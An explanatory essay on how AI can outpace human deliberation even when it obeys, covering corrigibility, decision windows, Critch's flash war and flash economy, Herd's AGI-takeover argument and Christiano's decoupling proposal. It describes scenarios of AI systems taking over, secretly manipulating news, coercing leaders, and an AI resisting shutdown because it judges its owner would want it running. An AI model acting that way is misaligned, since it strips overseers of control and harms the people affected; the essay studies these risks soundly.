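# How AI shortens the time people have to decide, even when it obeys them

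## What it means to run out of time while the AI obeys

Loss of control through speed is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will make events move faster than people can decide how to respond. This can happen even when AI systems follow every order, because two rivals using them can still leave each other less time to decide.

Suppose two battery makers each buy their materials through an AI system. At nine one morning the first firm's system, on its managers' instructions, offers every large lithium supplier an exclusive ten-year contract, and the offers expire at ten. The second firm's system detects the offers within a minute, works out that the firm will have to close two plants if the suppliers sign, drafts a counter-offer and waits. It will send the counter-offer, drop it or switch itself off, whichever the managers tell it to do. The managers have a little under an hour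 to decide whether to commit most of the company's cash for a decade, a choice they would normally argue over for weeks. The same problem would arise if the rivals were two states and the move were a troop deployment.

The second firm's managers are the *overseer*, the person or body whose instructions an AI system follows. They lack time for *deliberation*, which means working out what they want and what to do, alone or with others, before acting.

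### Why obedience leaves the clock alone

*Intent alignment* is one of two main terms researchers use for an AI system's good behavior towards its overseer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), calls a system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition is about motives, so an assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Teaching it more about H would make it better at helping H but not more aligned. Christiano used the phrase "intent alignment" for the same property in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP.

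The other term, *corrigible* AI, means a system that accepts correction, redirection and shutdown by the people in charge of it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, want a system's overriding objective to be empowering particular people to guide, correct and control it.

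A system can meet any of these definitions whether its overseer has a month or a minute to decide. The overseer can instruct only that system, and the deadline is set by a different one. If the second battery maker switches its system off at half past nine, the system complies, but the lithium offers still expire at ten.

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) describes a broader notion of corrigibility that does touch on time. Among other things, he wants an AI that helps him avoid unpleasant surprises, make better decisions and stay in effective control of his resources. Such an AI would presumably try to get its overseer more time, perhaps by asking the suppliers for an extension, but it might fail. It also has to judge when to interrupt, since every question to the overseer uses up some of the hour. Christiano accepts that an aligned system can misjudge this and stay silent when it should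 have asked.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) pointed out that people may understand what a fast machine is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism is too late to matter. He imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximises output. The owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An off switch could have saved him if he had known in time, whereas the battery maker's managers know what is happening and have a switch, but gain nothing by using it.

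### The arithmetic of the decision window

A *decision window* is the time between learning that a choice is needed and the point when the choice can no longer change the outcome. Safety engineers have used similar quantities for years. Sherry (2025), in slides on people taking over from automation, uses an "available operational time window" that runs from the triggering condition to the hazardous event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in guidance on how plant crews respond to fires, asks analysts how much time there is before an undesired end state, when the crew gets its cue, how long the crew needs to detect, diagnose and decide, and how long it needs to carry out the response, including walking to the equipment. If the time required exceeds the time available, analysts set the probability of human error to 1.0, which treats the action as certain to fail.

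Plant crews mostly decide by following a written procedure, so the NRC can treat deciding as one more step in the response. The battery maker's managers have no procedure for their choice. It helps to separate the process around a decision from the thinking itself:

time for thought = time until the event takes effect − (time to detect + time to understand + time to authorise + time to carry out)

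"Understand" means finding out what has happened, and "authorise" means getting formal approval. The remaining time is for deliberation. The figures below are illustrative, not measured.

| Case | Until the event takes effect | Process | Left for thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 72 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| AI on both sides | 6 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| AI on both sides, slower event | 48 hours | 1 hour | 47 hours |
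| AI on both sides, fast event, two days' warning | 54 hours | 1 hour | 53 hours |

With AI on both sides, the process runs 48 times faster, but the people in charge still lose 19 hours of thinking time because the rival's AI brought the deadline forward by 66 hours and their own AI saved only 47. Their AI can't save more than the 48 hours the old process took, so once the deadline has moved forward by more than that, no gain in efficiency can restore the original 24 hours of thinking time.

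AI can also lengthen the window. With a one-hour process, the overseer gains time whenever the event takes more than 25 hours to take effect. Better forecasting helps too. In the last row, the rival moves as fast as before, but the overseer's AI predicts the move two days early. Whether AI leaves people less time depends on whether it speeds up events by more hours than it cuts from the process.

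People have less time to decide than it first appears, because AI does not speed up the human parts of the process. If the law requires a cabinet vote and ministers need four hours to assemble, a six-hour deadline leaves less than two hours for thought, however fast the software is. This pattern, in which technology and events speed up but human thought and institutions do not, is called *asymmetric acceleration*.

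People can also use up all the time they have trying to understand the situation. Sherry's example is Air France 447, the airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its airspeed sensors froze intermittently, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then had the controls, which is all that an obedient machine can hand over, but they were flying at night in a storm, receiving streams of error messages, and did not know what was going on.

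### The AI Impacts argument

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the general worry in 2024 in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-run future.) Their argument starts from the empirical claim that advancing AI may produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. They list doubts about this claim among their counterarguments.

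They then claim that faster change weakens human control, because people need time to make choices that are better than random. They use "control" to mean fairly ordinary things, such as noticing a problem while it is small, adjusting course, or understanding a situation before choosing a response. This premise has the firmest support of the four. Neerincx et al., writing about teams of people and AI agents, draw on models in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches some threshold and then decides. Time pressure may lower the threshold, which makes decisions faster and potentially less accurate. But this is evidence that decisions get worse gradually, and a hurried choice is usually still much better than a random one.

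The argument needs more than a gradual loss, because its next premise is that events could become so fast that human involvement is negligible. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* compares this to the computer game Tetris, where the pieces fall ever faster and the player's moves get worse until the player loses. Tetris keeps speeding up until that happens, but the world might not. The five hours in the example above leave people little time to decide, but enough for their involvement to matter. Someone could reject this premise and still expect rushed boards and cabinets to do serious damage.

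Finally, Grace, Young and Hart claim that if people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it is likely to be bad by human standards. Whether the AI obeys matters most for this claim, but they do not specify whether the systems they have in mind obey anyone. If the systems do, and really try to do what their overseers want, the outcome might still be tolerable even if events move too fast for the overseers to keep up.

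"Speed" has four senses in this argument, and the time people have to respond differs in each. AI may act faster than the people whose work it takes over, as in the lithium case, where people have minutes or hours. (Grace, Young and Hart count this as a form of another argument, that people lose control because AI outperforms them.) New AI systems may arrive faster than comparably important technologies did in the past, which leaves regulators and safety researchers perhaps months to learn from one system before the next. AI may also speed up the development of other technologies, including weapons, so that a defence ministry used to planning over decades has to respond to a new weapon within a year or two. And society may change faster in response to technology, while legislatures and courts still take years to settle a single question. A remedy for one kind of speed may not help with another,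 since a five-minute trading halt would help with AI that acts quickly but not with a parliament that is three years behind.

The list names one person who probably endorses the speed argument, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the 2021 passage that AI Impacts quotes, he worries that highly capable AI agents may arrive so soon after the first serious warning signs that researchers and policymakers will not have time to absorb the evidence. He is not discussing rivals with obedient systems. The AI Impacts argument is useful for thinking about that case, but few people have declared support for it there.

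Grace, Young and Hart illustrate the problem with a car. Even a car with perfect brakes needs room to stop, because it keeps moving until the driver reacts. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, gives the Highway Code's figures for this "thinking distance" as 6 metres at 20 miles per hour and 21 metres at 70. According to the road safety charity Brake, those figures assume an alert driver who reacts in 0.67 seconds, whereas the research laboratory TRL concluded from the academic literature that the average is 1.5 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 47 metres before touching the pedal.

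A corrigible AI system is like a perfect brake here. It responds as soon as the overseer presses it, but it doesn't shorten the second and a half before that. Unlike a driver, who loses little by slowing down when the road feels too fast, a firm or state that slows down may lose to a rival that does not. The rival's gain from acting first is its *first-mover advantage*.

### Three ways to fail

People can run short of time in three ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

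The simplest failure is that people have no time to decide. Procedures take up all the time available, or the event is over before anyone notices it, as when automated orders drive a market down and back up within minutes. Nobody chose the outcome, so investigators will find no human decision to examine.

Sometimes a person has only a minute to accept or refuse an option the AI has prepared. Formally this is a *human in the loop*, an arrangement in which a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out. In practice the person can't check the recommendation in that time, and *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, leads them to approve it. Officers who approve targets that software has selected can end up in this position. AI Impacts gives the example of Henry VI of England, a child monarch who held official power but could hardly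 use it in his own interest because his advisers were so much more competent. They mean it to illustrate inferior ability, but a capable adult with sixty seconds is not much better placed. This failure is hard to see from outside, because a log that shows only that a manager approved a contract looks the same whether the manager considered it for a minute or a week.

The remaining failure is choosing in advance to let the machine decide. After the lithium morning, the second firm's managers might give their system standing permission to match any rival offer up to some limit. They can take as long as they like to set this rule, but they are planning for an imagined case, and when the real one differs they have no time to change the rule. Delegating like this is often sensible, as with an airbag, which has to inflate before anyone could decide, but it makes getting the instruction right very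 important.

Wiener wrote that if a machine acts too quickly for people to interfere once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really desire. His hardest case was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. Its programmers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by those rules in a way that destroyed the country. An intent-aligned system reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because it can still be wrong about what its overseer would want in a situation that neither of them foresaw.

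Some advance choices are worth making only if nobody can reverse them, which directly conflicts with corrigibility. In the discussion beneath *Corrigibility*, one commenter considers a "treaty AI" that enforces an agreement between two parties. If either party could correct the AI, the agreement would bind no one. The commenter suggests giving the power of correction to a judiciary, which could work more slowly than the AI, but acknowledges that this leaves open how to construct the judiciary.

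## The case that competition removes the time to decide

On this view, a firm or state that stops to deliberate falls behind one that lets its AI proceed, so each gives up time to deliberate in order to keep pace. The view combines the claim that AI will bring on important events much faster than before with the claim that rivals will then have too much to lose by waiting.

### A century in a decade

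MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that this would require the world's total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, or slightly less than double every year. They conservatively project that it would grow about ten-million-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers. They allow that slow experiments and scarce equipment could raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still below their projection. The argument assumes that AI matches human researchers and keeps improving afterwards, which they consider likely but not certain.

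To convey what such a decade would be like, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925, so that every interval shrinks to a tenth. The Second World War takes seven months. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy decides how to answer the ultimatum of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 20 minutes, which implies that the actual decision took a little over three hours.

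If human thought also ran ten times faster, none of this would matter, because people would make the same choices sooner. The problem is asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up and thought does not. Only the ratio between the two speeds matters, so keeping technology at its normal pace and giving people a tenth of the time would have the same effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also ask the reader to imagine the last century with everyone awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day.

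The missile crisis figures need careful reading, because much of the crisis consisted of people in Moscow and Washington writing letters and arguing about them. Faster technology alone would not have made either side write faster. It would have brought crises closer together, so that on the compressed calendar the world has more than one nuclear close call a year. A single crisis would shrink from 13 days to 31 hours only if someone had a reason to act before the people involved had finished thinking.

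MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several such reasons. A leading military power that has an effective missile defence, and expects its rivals to build one, may feel pressure to strike before it loses its advantage. Companies or countries with the best technology might buy exclusive rights to minerals or power sites before others recognise their importance, much as the first battery maker did with lithium. Countries that take shortcuts on safety may grow faster than careful ones, which then lower their own standards to keep up.

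They also consider the reply that people should simply align superintelligent AI and let it deal with the rest. They accept that aligned AI could solve some of these problems and that AI advisers might help a great deal. But some of the problems will arrive before AI is good enough to solve them, and some human processes would stay slow even with its help. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, politicians serve fixed terms, and the people in charge will still decide partly based on what they already know.

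### Critch's flash war

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) is more concerned with incentives. "Multipolar" means that several powerful parties have advanced AI. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends towards the same outcome whichever participants carry out which steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. It makes little difference who walks in front. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Critch thinks some routes to disaster work like this, so aligning or switching off a particular AI system would not be enough to prevent them.

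His military example is a *flash war*. Two countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. With humans out of the loop, each country sets its system to retaliate with all-out annihilation as soon as it detects an attack. Country A's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. With humans in the loop, a team in each country watches the system's output, under public orders to retaliate in the same way. Country A's system malfunctions and gives one of the teams false information, and the war that follows again kills everyone.

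Both versions hold even if every AI defers to its overseer, because a perfectly corrigible system can still be inaccurate and mistake a flock of birds for a missile. In the version without humans in the loop, however, one could say that the two governments delegated badly, since they had all the time they wanted when they configured their systems.

That reply is weaker when people are watching the screens. They fail partly because of their standing orders and partly, though Critch leaves this implicit, because they have no time to discover that the warning is false. If they had a week to inspect the sensors, the war would probably not happen. Country B is in an even worse position. Once A's missiles are in the air, B's warning is accurate and its AI is obedient, but its team can only decide whether to carry out a threat that has already failed to deter A.

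According to an analysis from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, human involvement in war may only delay AI-driven escalation unless there is some way to halt it on all sides. Officers can pause their own side's machines but not the enemy's.

Critch accepts that more reliable detection would make a flash war less likely. But he considers the practice of deterring huge threats with huge threats an equally essential cause, because a false alarm would do much less damage without it. He also thinks slower wars give people more chances to make peace.

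A commenter on the post proposed a version that fits the case of obedient AI better than Critch's own. In it, leaders delegate military decisions to AI systems that mostly try to do what the leaders want but are worse at handling adversaries than the leaders believe. The systems recommend hair-trigger commitments, explain them openly and persuade the leaders in good faith. When something sets the commitments off, the war moves too fast for the leaders to step in, or they fear that taking back control halfway through would mean losing.

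Another reader doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems, and expected any AI powerful enough for the job to be able to forecast the danger. The first reader answered that leaders might see the systems excel at other tasks and wrongly assume they were good at this one too, especially with a rival close behind. The only precedent the first reader offered was governments' trust in overconfident military bureaucracies. The story is coherent, but its likelihood depends on how well leaders can spot the weaknesses of systems that outperform them at most things.

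### The Production Web and the flash economy

Critch's economic stories begin with software that can do managers' jobs. In the *Production Web*, companies that use it outpace the rest, trade more and more with one another, and within a few years replace nearly all their human workers. Their boards remain but can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The order of events makes little difference to the outcome. In one variant, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate to keep up with the flow of transactions, and countries with strict regulations either loosen them or fall behind.

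In the *flash economy*, this story takes little more than a year. It starts when a company launches a digital currency and free software for building decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). DAOs here are programs that look for profitable deals, broker them by email and take a cut.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Day 1 | The company releases the currency and the bargaining software |
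| Days 30 to 60 | Five DAOs are running, then dozens |
| Day 90 | Many DAOs can predict and deal with human institutions very reliably |
| Days 90 to 100 | News sites secretly run by DAOs leak true information that nudges companies towards deals |
| Day 150 | DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company |
| By month 6 | Building work begins on mines, factories and well-defended facilities |
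| Month 12 | A property DAO is putting up 100,000 free houses a day |
| Year 2 | Drones pressure heads of state into nuclear disarmament, and three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories |

By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the DAOs for basic needs and can't shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out. Governments react more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because for most of the story the DAOs seem to be doing good.

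Much of this story depends on AIs that don't obey. Critch describes the real objectives of these companies and DAOs as opaque networks of parameters, and says that people eventually recognise them as misaligned with human survival. A DAO that sends armed drones to presidents is not accepting correction from anyone. If each DAO obeyed an owner, the owner could order it to stop building factories. Pace would still be a problem, because five months is a short time for a legislature to notice a new kind of company, understand it and pass a law about it. An owner who stopped alone might also lose the business to another DAO. But because the story combines the problem of pace with misalignment, it can't show how much harm pace alone would do.

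### Where would an aligned firm go wrong?

Paul Christiano made roughly this objection in the comments. He asked at what point an aligned firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Such a firm would also automate, trade and produce as efficiently as it could to make its shareholders richer, but it would let them decide how to use the proceeds. He also asked why an aligned automated chief executive would not warn its board that all the companies were heading for disaster. He thought the story was risky only to the extent that its AI systems were misaligned.

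Critch replied that the board would already have told the executive not to wait for such conversations. In his account, the automated executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. The board comes to see these meetings as slow and bureaucratic, and tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

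This is a good description of how people could lose the time to decide even when AI obeys them. The executive follows every instruction, including the one that takes away the board's chance to think. Christiano still considered it misaligned. He saw it as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent, which is a system that keeps its overseer happy with each decision while drifting away from what the overseer really wants.

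The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the executives by corrigibility or by intent alignment. An executive that warns the board and then complies may well be corrigible. An intent-aligned executive would presumably do more, such as drafting a truce and taking it to the other companies' executives. Another commenter asked why Critch's executives would not do that. Christiano agreed that being aligned does not make a system successful at bargaining. Critch's story therefore still holds in a narrower form, in which the executives want a truce on their boards' behalf but fail to get one.

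Christiano also doubted that competition punishes careful firms very hard. Suppose that the average investor reinvests 99% of their income and one investor reinvests only 95%. By his reckoning, that investor's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If growth is simply proportional to the savings rate, the loss is even smaller, about 31%.)

In an economy that doubles every year, a firm that stands still for a week while its board thinks ends up about 1.3% smaller relative to its rivals. It could withstand quite a few weeks like that, but not one in which a rival signed up every lithium supplier. So ordinary competition over growth leaves firms some time to think, and the pressure is worst where a single move can decide the contest.

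Critch doubted that the costs would stay small. He estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology this century until it drove humanity extinct. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. These are personal judgments, and he said both had fallen significantly over roughly the previous three years.

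### Herd's argument about AI that follows orders

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) assumes that researchers succeed in aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. He expects the first such systems to follow orders, partly because the people in charge of AGI projects like power, and partly because he thinks obedience is easier to build than good values. Unless someone prevents it, more and more people will then control an AGI that can make itself more intelligent without human help.

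Any of them could order their system to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd imagines it building factories that make more factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary, until it has a weapon that works. He compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others whatever they do, even though all would prefer that nobody did. He calls it "non-iterated" because there is only one round. Whoever attacks first probably wins, and a vicious person might attack while better people were still hoping for peace.

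This argument separates the danger from disobedience more cleanly than Critch's stories do, because every AI in it does as it is told. The attacker can spend a year deciding whether to attack, but the victims have no time to decide anything because the attacker prepares in secret. Anyone who understands this has a reason to cut their own deliberation short, and that reason gets stronger as more people acquire AGI.

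The argument depends heavily on secrecy and on attack being easier than defence. Herd cites a similar analysis by Eli Tyre, in which the need to act early depends on whether offence or an advantage in intelligence would decide the conflict, and whether attackers could develop the means cheaply or quietly. Herd supports this mostly by observing that explosions are harder to stop than to set off by surprise. He acknowledges that the world has survived a fairly similar standoff with nuclear weapons, but points out that it has had only nine participants.

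After two days of discussion, Herd added that none of the suggestions in the comments seemed workable to him. He thought people could survive if a handful of governments controlled these systems, but not indefinitely unless the AIs came up with new ways to coordinate. He had expected the first group with AGI to hold back from a *pivotal act*, a drastic step that stops anyone else from developing AGI. He now thought the danger was so obvious that the group would probably attempt one, even at considerable risk. The best outcome he could hope for was that the first people to talk with a superhuman AI would grasp the problem, declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits and use their AI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible.

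If Herd's revised forecast is right, the leading group is also short of time, because it has to choose between taking a dangerous action and accepting a dangerous future before the next group catches up.

### When waiting is the losing move

A small game shows what these arguments have in common. Suppose two overseers, A and B, each have an obedient AI and a move they could make against the other. Each overseer can wait and think, or let the AI act at once. The payoffs below are illustrative. A's payoff is listed first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

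| | B waits | B lets its AI act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A lets its AI act | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by waiting and 5 by acting. If B acts, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by acting. A does better by acting in either case, and so does B, so both act and get 2 each instead of the 4 they would get if both waited. Either overseer could tell its AI to stop, and the AI would comply, but neither has any reason to do so.

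Now suppose that acting alone yields only 3 instead of 5. Each overseer then does better by waiting if the other waits, so mutual waiting is stable. Mutual acting is still stable too, because an overseer who expects the other to act gets 2 by acting and only 1 by waiting.

Which of the two happens depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks that B will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A on average and acting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Waiting is better when *p* is more than one half. More generally, if acting alone is worth *g*, and *g* is less than 4, A should wait only if *p* is greater than 1/(5 − *g*). When *g* is 3.9, A has to be about 91% sure that B will wait. A rumour that B is preparing to act could then be enough to make A act, even if B intended to wait.

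Reducing what an overseer can lose by waiting also helps. If the payoff for acting alone stays at 3, but an overseer who waits while the other acts gets 2.5 instead of 1, waiting is the better choice whatever the other side does. A state could achieve something like this with forces that would survive a first strike, and a battery maker could do so with a large stockpile of lithium.

Repetition can make waiting worthwhile even with the original payoffs. Suppose each overseer waits until the other acts, then acts in every later round. An overseer who acts first gains one point in that round, getting 5 instead of 4, but loses two points in every later round, when both get 2 instead of 4. If the chance of another round is always at least one in three, waiting is at least as good as acting first. Firms that bid against each other every quarter may well be in this position, but Herd's victims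 never get a second round.

The table does not include speed, but speed helps determine how much an overseer gains by acting alone. If B can see A's move and answer it before it takes effect, A gains little from its head start and ends up with something close to the 2 that each gets when both act. The argument that competition removes the time to decide therefore depends on moves being too fast or too well hidden for the other side to answer, hard to reverse, and rewarding enough to make acting alone better than both sides waiting. It also depends on the rivals being unable to make a binding agreement to wait.

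The remaining assumption is that both sides do badly when both let their AI act. The payoff of 2 reflects everything people lose when AI systems compete before their overseers have worked out what they want. Christiano's proposal of *decoupling*, in which AI systems compete on people's behalf while the people deliberate separately and without hurry, implies that this payoff could be close to 4.

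## The case that obedient AI can protect the time to decide

Christiano proposed decoupling in 2021 as a way to let rivals compete at full speed without taking away anyone's time to think.

### How decoupling works

Deliberation, in Christiano's sense, includes working out what we want, learning about the world, settling disagreements and finding better ways to do these things. Competition includes making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns and fighting wars. When people deliberate, they hand a decision to an AI only if they trust its judgment more than their own, but when they compete, they hand it to the first AI available. Christiano fears that as AI speeds up competition, people will end up with a future they never chose.

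In Christiano's example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. He treats this pause as the special case of decoupling in which deliberation finishes before competition starts. He thinks it would be hard to achieve, because Alice and Bob would have to halt any fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage.

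They could also compete now and think after the competition is over. People can already do this to some extent, but years of competing change them. By the time Alice sits down to think, she may have adopted whatever beliefs helped her win.

With aligned AI, both things can happen at once:

1. Alice and Bob each hand their side of the competition to an AI system, which earns money, keeps its owner safe and fights if it has to.
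2. The systems build up *flexible influence*, meaning resources and positions that will be useful whatever their owners eventually decide to do.
3. Alice and Bob think and talk at a pace that suits them.
4. Once either has a clearer idea of what they want, they tell their AI how to use what it has gathered.

Eventually Alice's own efforts would add so little to her AI's work that she could ignore the competition without being worse off. Christiano pictures people still living recognisable lives and changing slowly, even while the economy around them grows explosively.

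Decoupling requires more than obedience. The second battery maker's system waited for approval, so it couldn't compete while its managers were thinking. Under decoupling, the managers would have told it beforehand to keep the firm in business and its options open. It would then answer the lithium offers itself, perhaps by signing three-year contracts with two suppliers, and it would still stop if the managers told it to. The managers get time to think by giving up approval of individual moves. They therefore depend on the system to judge correctly what they would accept, and to be competent enough to protect them from the effects of the competition.

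### The strategy-stealing assumption

Alice can safely take time to think only if her AI keeps up with Bob's in the meantime. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to expect that it will. The paper is about people competing against AI with goals of its own. It assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. The same reasoning applies to a human rival who already knows what he wants.

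The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, having an extra mark on the board never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. Christiano has no comparable proof for the real world. He imagines Alice's AI using whatever method Bob's AI uses to find good plans, rather than watching Bob's AI and copying it.

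Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99% in 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with the same share as the AI, so people keep 99% in expectation. Christiano takes this argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. By the same logic, if Alice starts with 40% and Bob with 60%, she should still have about 40% when she finishes thinking, but someone who starts with almost nothing should still have almost nothing.

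The argument is plausible because most ways of gaining resources work equally well whatever the resources are for. If Bob's AI can make a fortune designing chips, so can Alice's. But some strategies are harder to copy. If Bob gains by dealing mainly with people who share his values, Alice can do the same only if her values are at least as common as his.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not learn to build aligned AI at all, which would not be a problem for rivals whose systems are aligned. Several others would be:

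- People are fragile. Someone who wants people to survive has to protect them, while an opponent who doesn't care can threaten to release an engineered plague. Christiano thinks that putting people in storage and reviving them later would work as a last resort, but that most people would hate it and that it almost certainly won't be necessary.
- A minority can make threats that a majority can't copy. If 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another, the 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. He has no firm view on how serious this is but can imagine it being a big deal.
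- Some parties may accept risks that others won't. Christiano worries less about this, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident.
- People want things besides influence. If the AI with 1% of resources spends everything on gaining influence and people spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with about 9% of the total.
- Parties with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to form alliances. Christiano thinks people could largely make up for this by dividing gains fairly or by holding lotteries for control of them.

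The threats are the most worrying of these for rivals with obedient AI, because the side that cares less about the people at risk can make moves the other won't match.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough that people can treat it as true and then study the exceptions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that people who had solved alignment, controlled 99% of resources and weren't fighting among themselves would probably keep their share. He was less clear about how the world would reach that situation. Alice and Bob don't meet his last condition because they are fighting each other.

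### Can a corrigible system keep up?

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption* that corrigibility conflicts with competitiveness, because an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that plans without them. He compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman opponent. She may know that the opponent is taking better positions, but that knowledge doesn't help her if her AI only serves her own ideas about how to play. To win, she has to let her AI play the whole game.

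Christiano replied that he had much broader instructions in mind. An owner would say something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" rather than "start a car company". If she expected the resources her rivals were gathering to be more useful than her own, she would want to gather the same ones.

Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writings described systems serving far narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano was using the narrow meaning to argue that such systems were safe and the broad one to argue that they were competitive. Christiano said the narrow systems were a step in training, and the systems people finally used would be more capable. He also explained that he used "preferences" to mean roughly what a person would want on reflection, not just what they say now.

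This led Dai to a harder problem, which is that an AI might resist its owner's attempt to switch it off if it concludes that she would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people might want to require systems to take correction in every case, as a safeguard, even where they wouldn't prefer that on reflection. Decoupling therefore involves a trade-off. An AI that acts on predictions of what Alice would want needs less of her time, but it also has more room to depart from what she says. Even if she keeps the off switch, she may be unable to judge whether to use it.

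### Which decisions can wait

Decoupling works best for choices that lose little by waiting. The clearest example is deciding what to do with resources in the very long run. In the discussion of his 2021 proposal, Christiano guessed that each year's delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the value of space. At that rate, the loss from a thousand years of thought would be about a millionth.

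Other choices come up during the competition, and someone or something has to make them then.

| Decision | Can it wait? | What decoupling offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to do with resources in the end | Yes, if the AI can keep them safe | Nearly all the time the owner wants |
| Which resources to gather | No | The AI picks those that would serve many purposes |
| Which risks to run | No | The AI keeps within limits set earlier |
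| Whom to ally with | Sometimes | The AI makes short deals and avoids permanent ones where it can |
| Whether to retaliate | Rarely | The AI defends its owner or follows an earlier instruction |
| What to agree with a rival before either is ahead | No | Very little, because the competition continues |

The AI can't settle every question by working out what keeps its owner's options open, and retaliation is an example. Suppose Bob's AI disables some of Alice's satellites. Her AI could absorb the loss, negotiate, or destroy the factory that built Bob's weapons, with the workers inside. Each response might leave Alice with about the same share of the world's resources, so the strategy-stealing assumption gives no basis for choosing between them. The choice depends on how many deaths she would accept to deter another attack, which is the kind of question she had hoped to have time to think about.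 She could leave a standing instruction, but she would have to write it before she knew what Bob had done.

Alliances are difficult for a similar reason. A potential ally may offer protection only today, and only in exchange for a binding promise about how Alice will use her resources after the competition. If her AI accepts, it gives up part of the choice it was meant to preserve for her. If it refuses, she may have fewer resources left to decide about.

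One commenter on Christiano's proposal thought that there would be too many cases like these for it to work. In a sufficiently strange situation, the owner may not know what she intends, and her AI may be unable to work it out. The AI then needs her to deliberate more, but decoupling was supposed to keep her deliberation separate from the competition. The commenter expected competition to keep producing stranger situations, partly because rivals gain by surprising each other, and to quickly overwhelm the people in charge unless it was strongly limited.

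How much time decoupling protects would depend on how often this happens, which Christiano does not estimate. If Alice's AI has to ask her something twice a year, she can get on with her thinking. If it has to ask every hour, she is back in the same position as the battery maker's managers.

In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Dai also suggested that some important decisions may have an early deadline, measured by how much computing anyone has done rather than by days. He was thinking partly of bargaining between civilisations that can only reason about each other. A party that works out what the other will do before committing itself may lose the chance to commit first. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, replied that only relevant thinking should count. An AI could design better cooling for computers without bringing the deadline closer, but reasoning about how to bargain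 would bring it closer. If Dai is right, faster thinking doesn't give people more time for such decisions, because it also makes the deadline arrive sooner.

### Persuasion gets through the barrier

Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other and settle their differences. But talking also lets each mislead the other, by leaving things out or playing on fears and biases. Each then has a reason to become smarter faster, to manipulate the other or resist manipulation, so the race starts again within the deliberation that decoupling was meant to protect.

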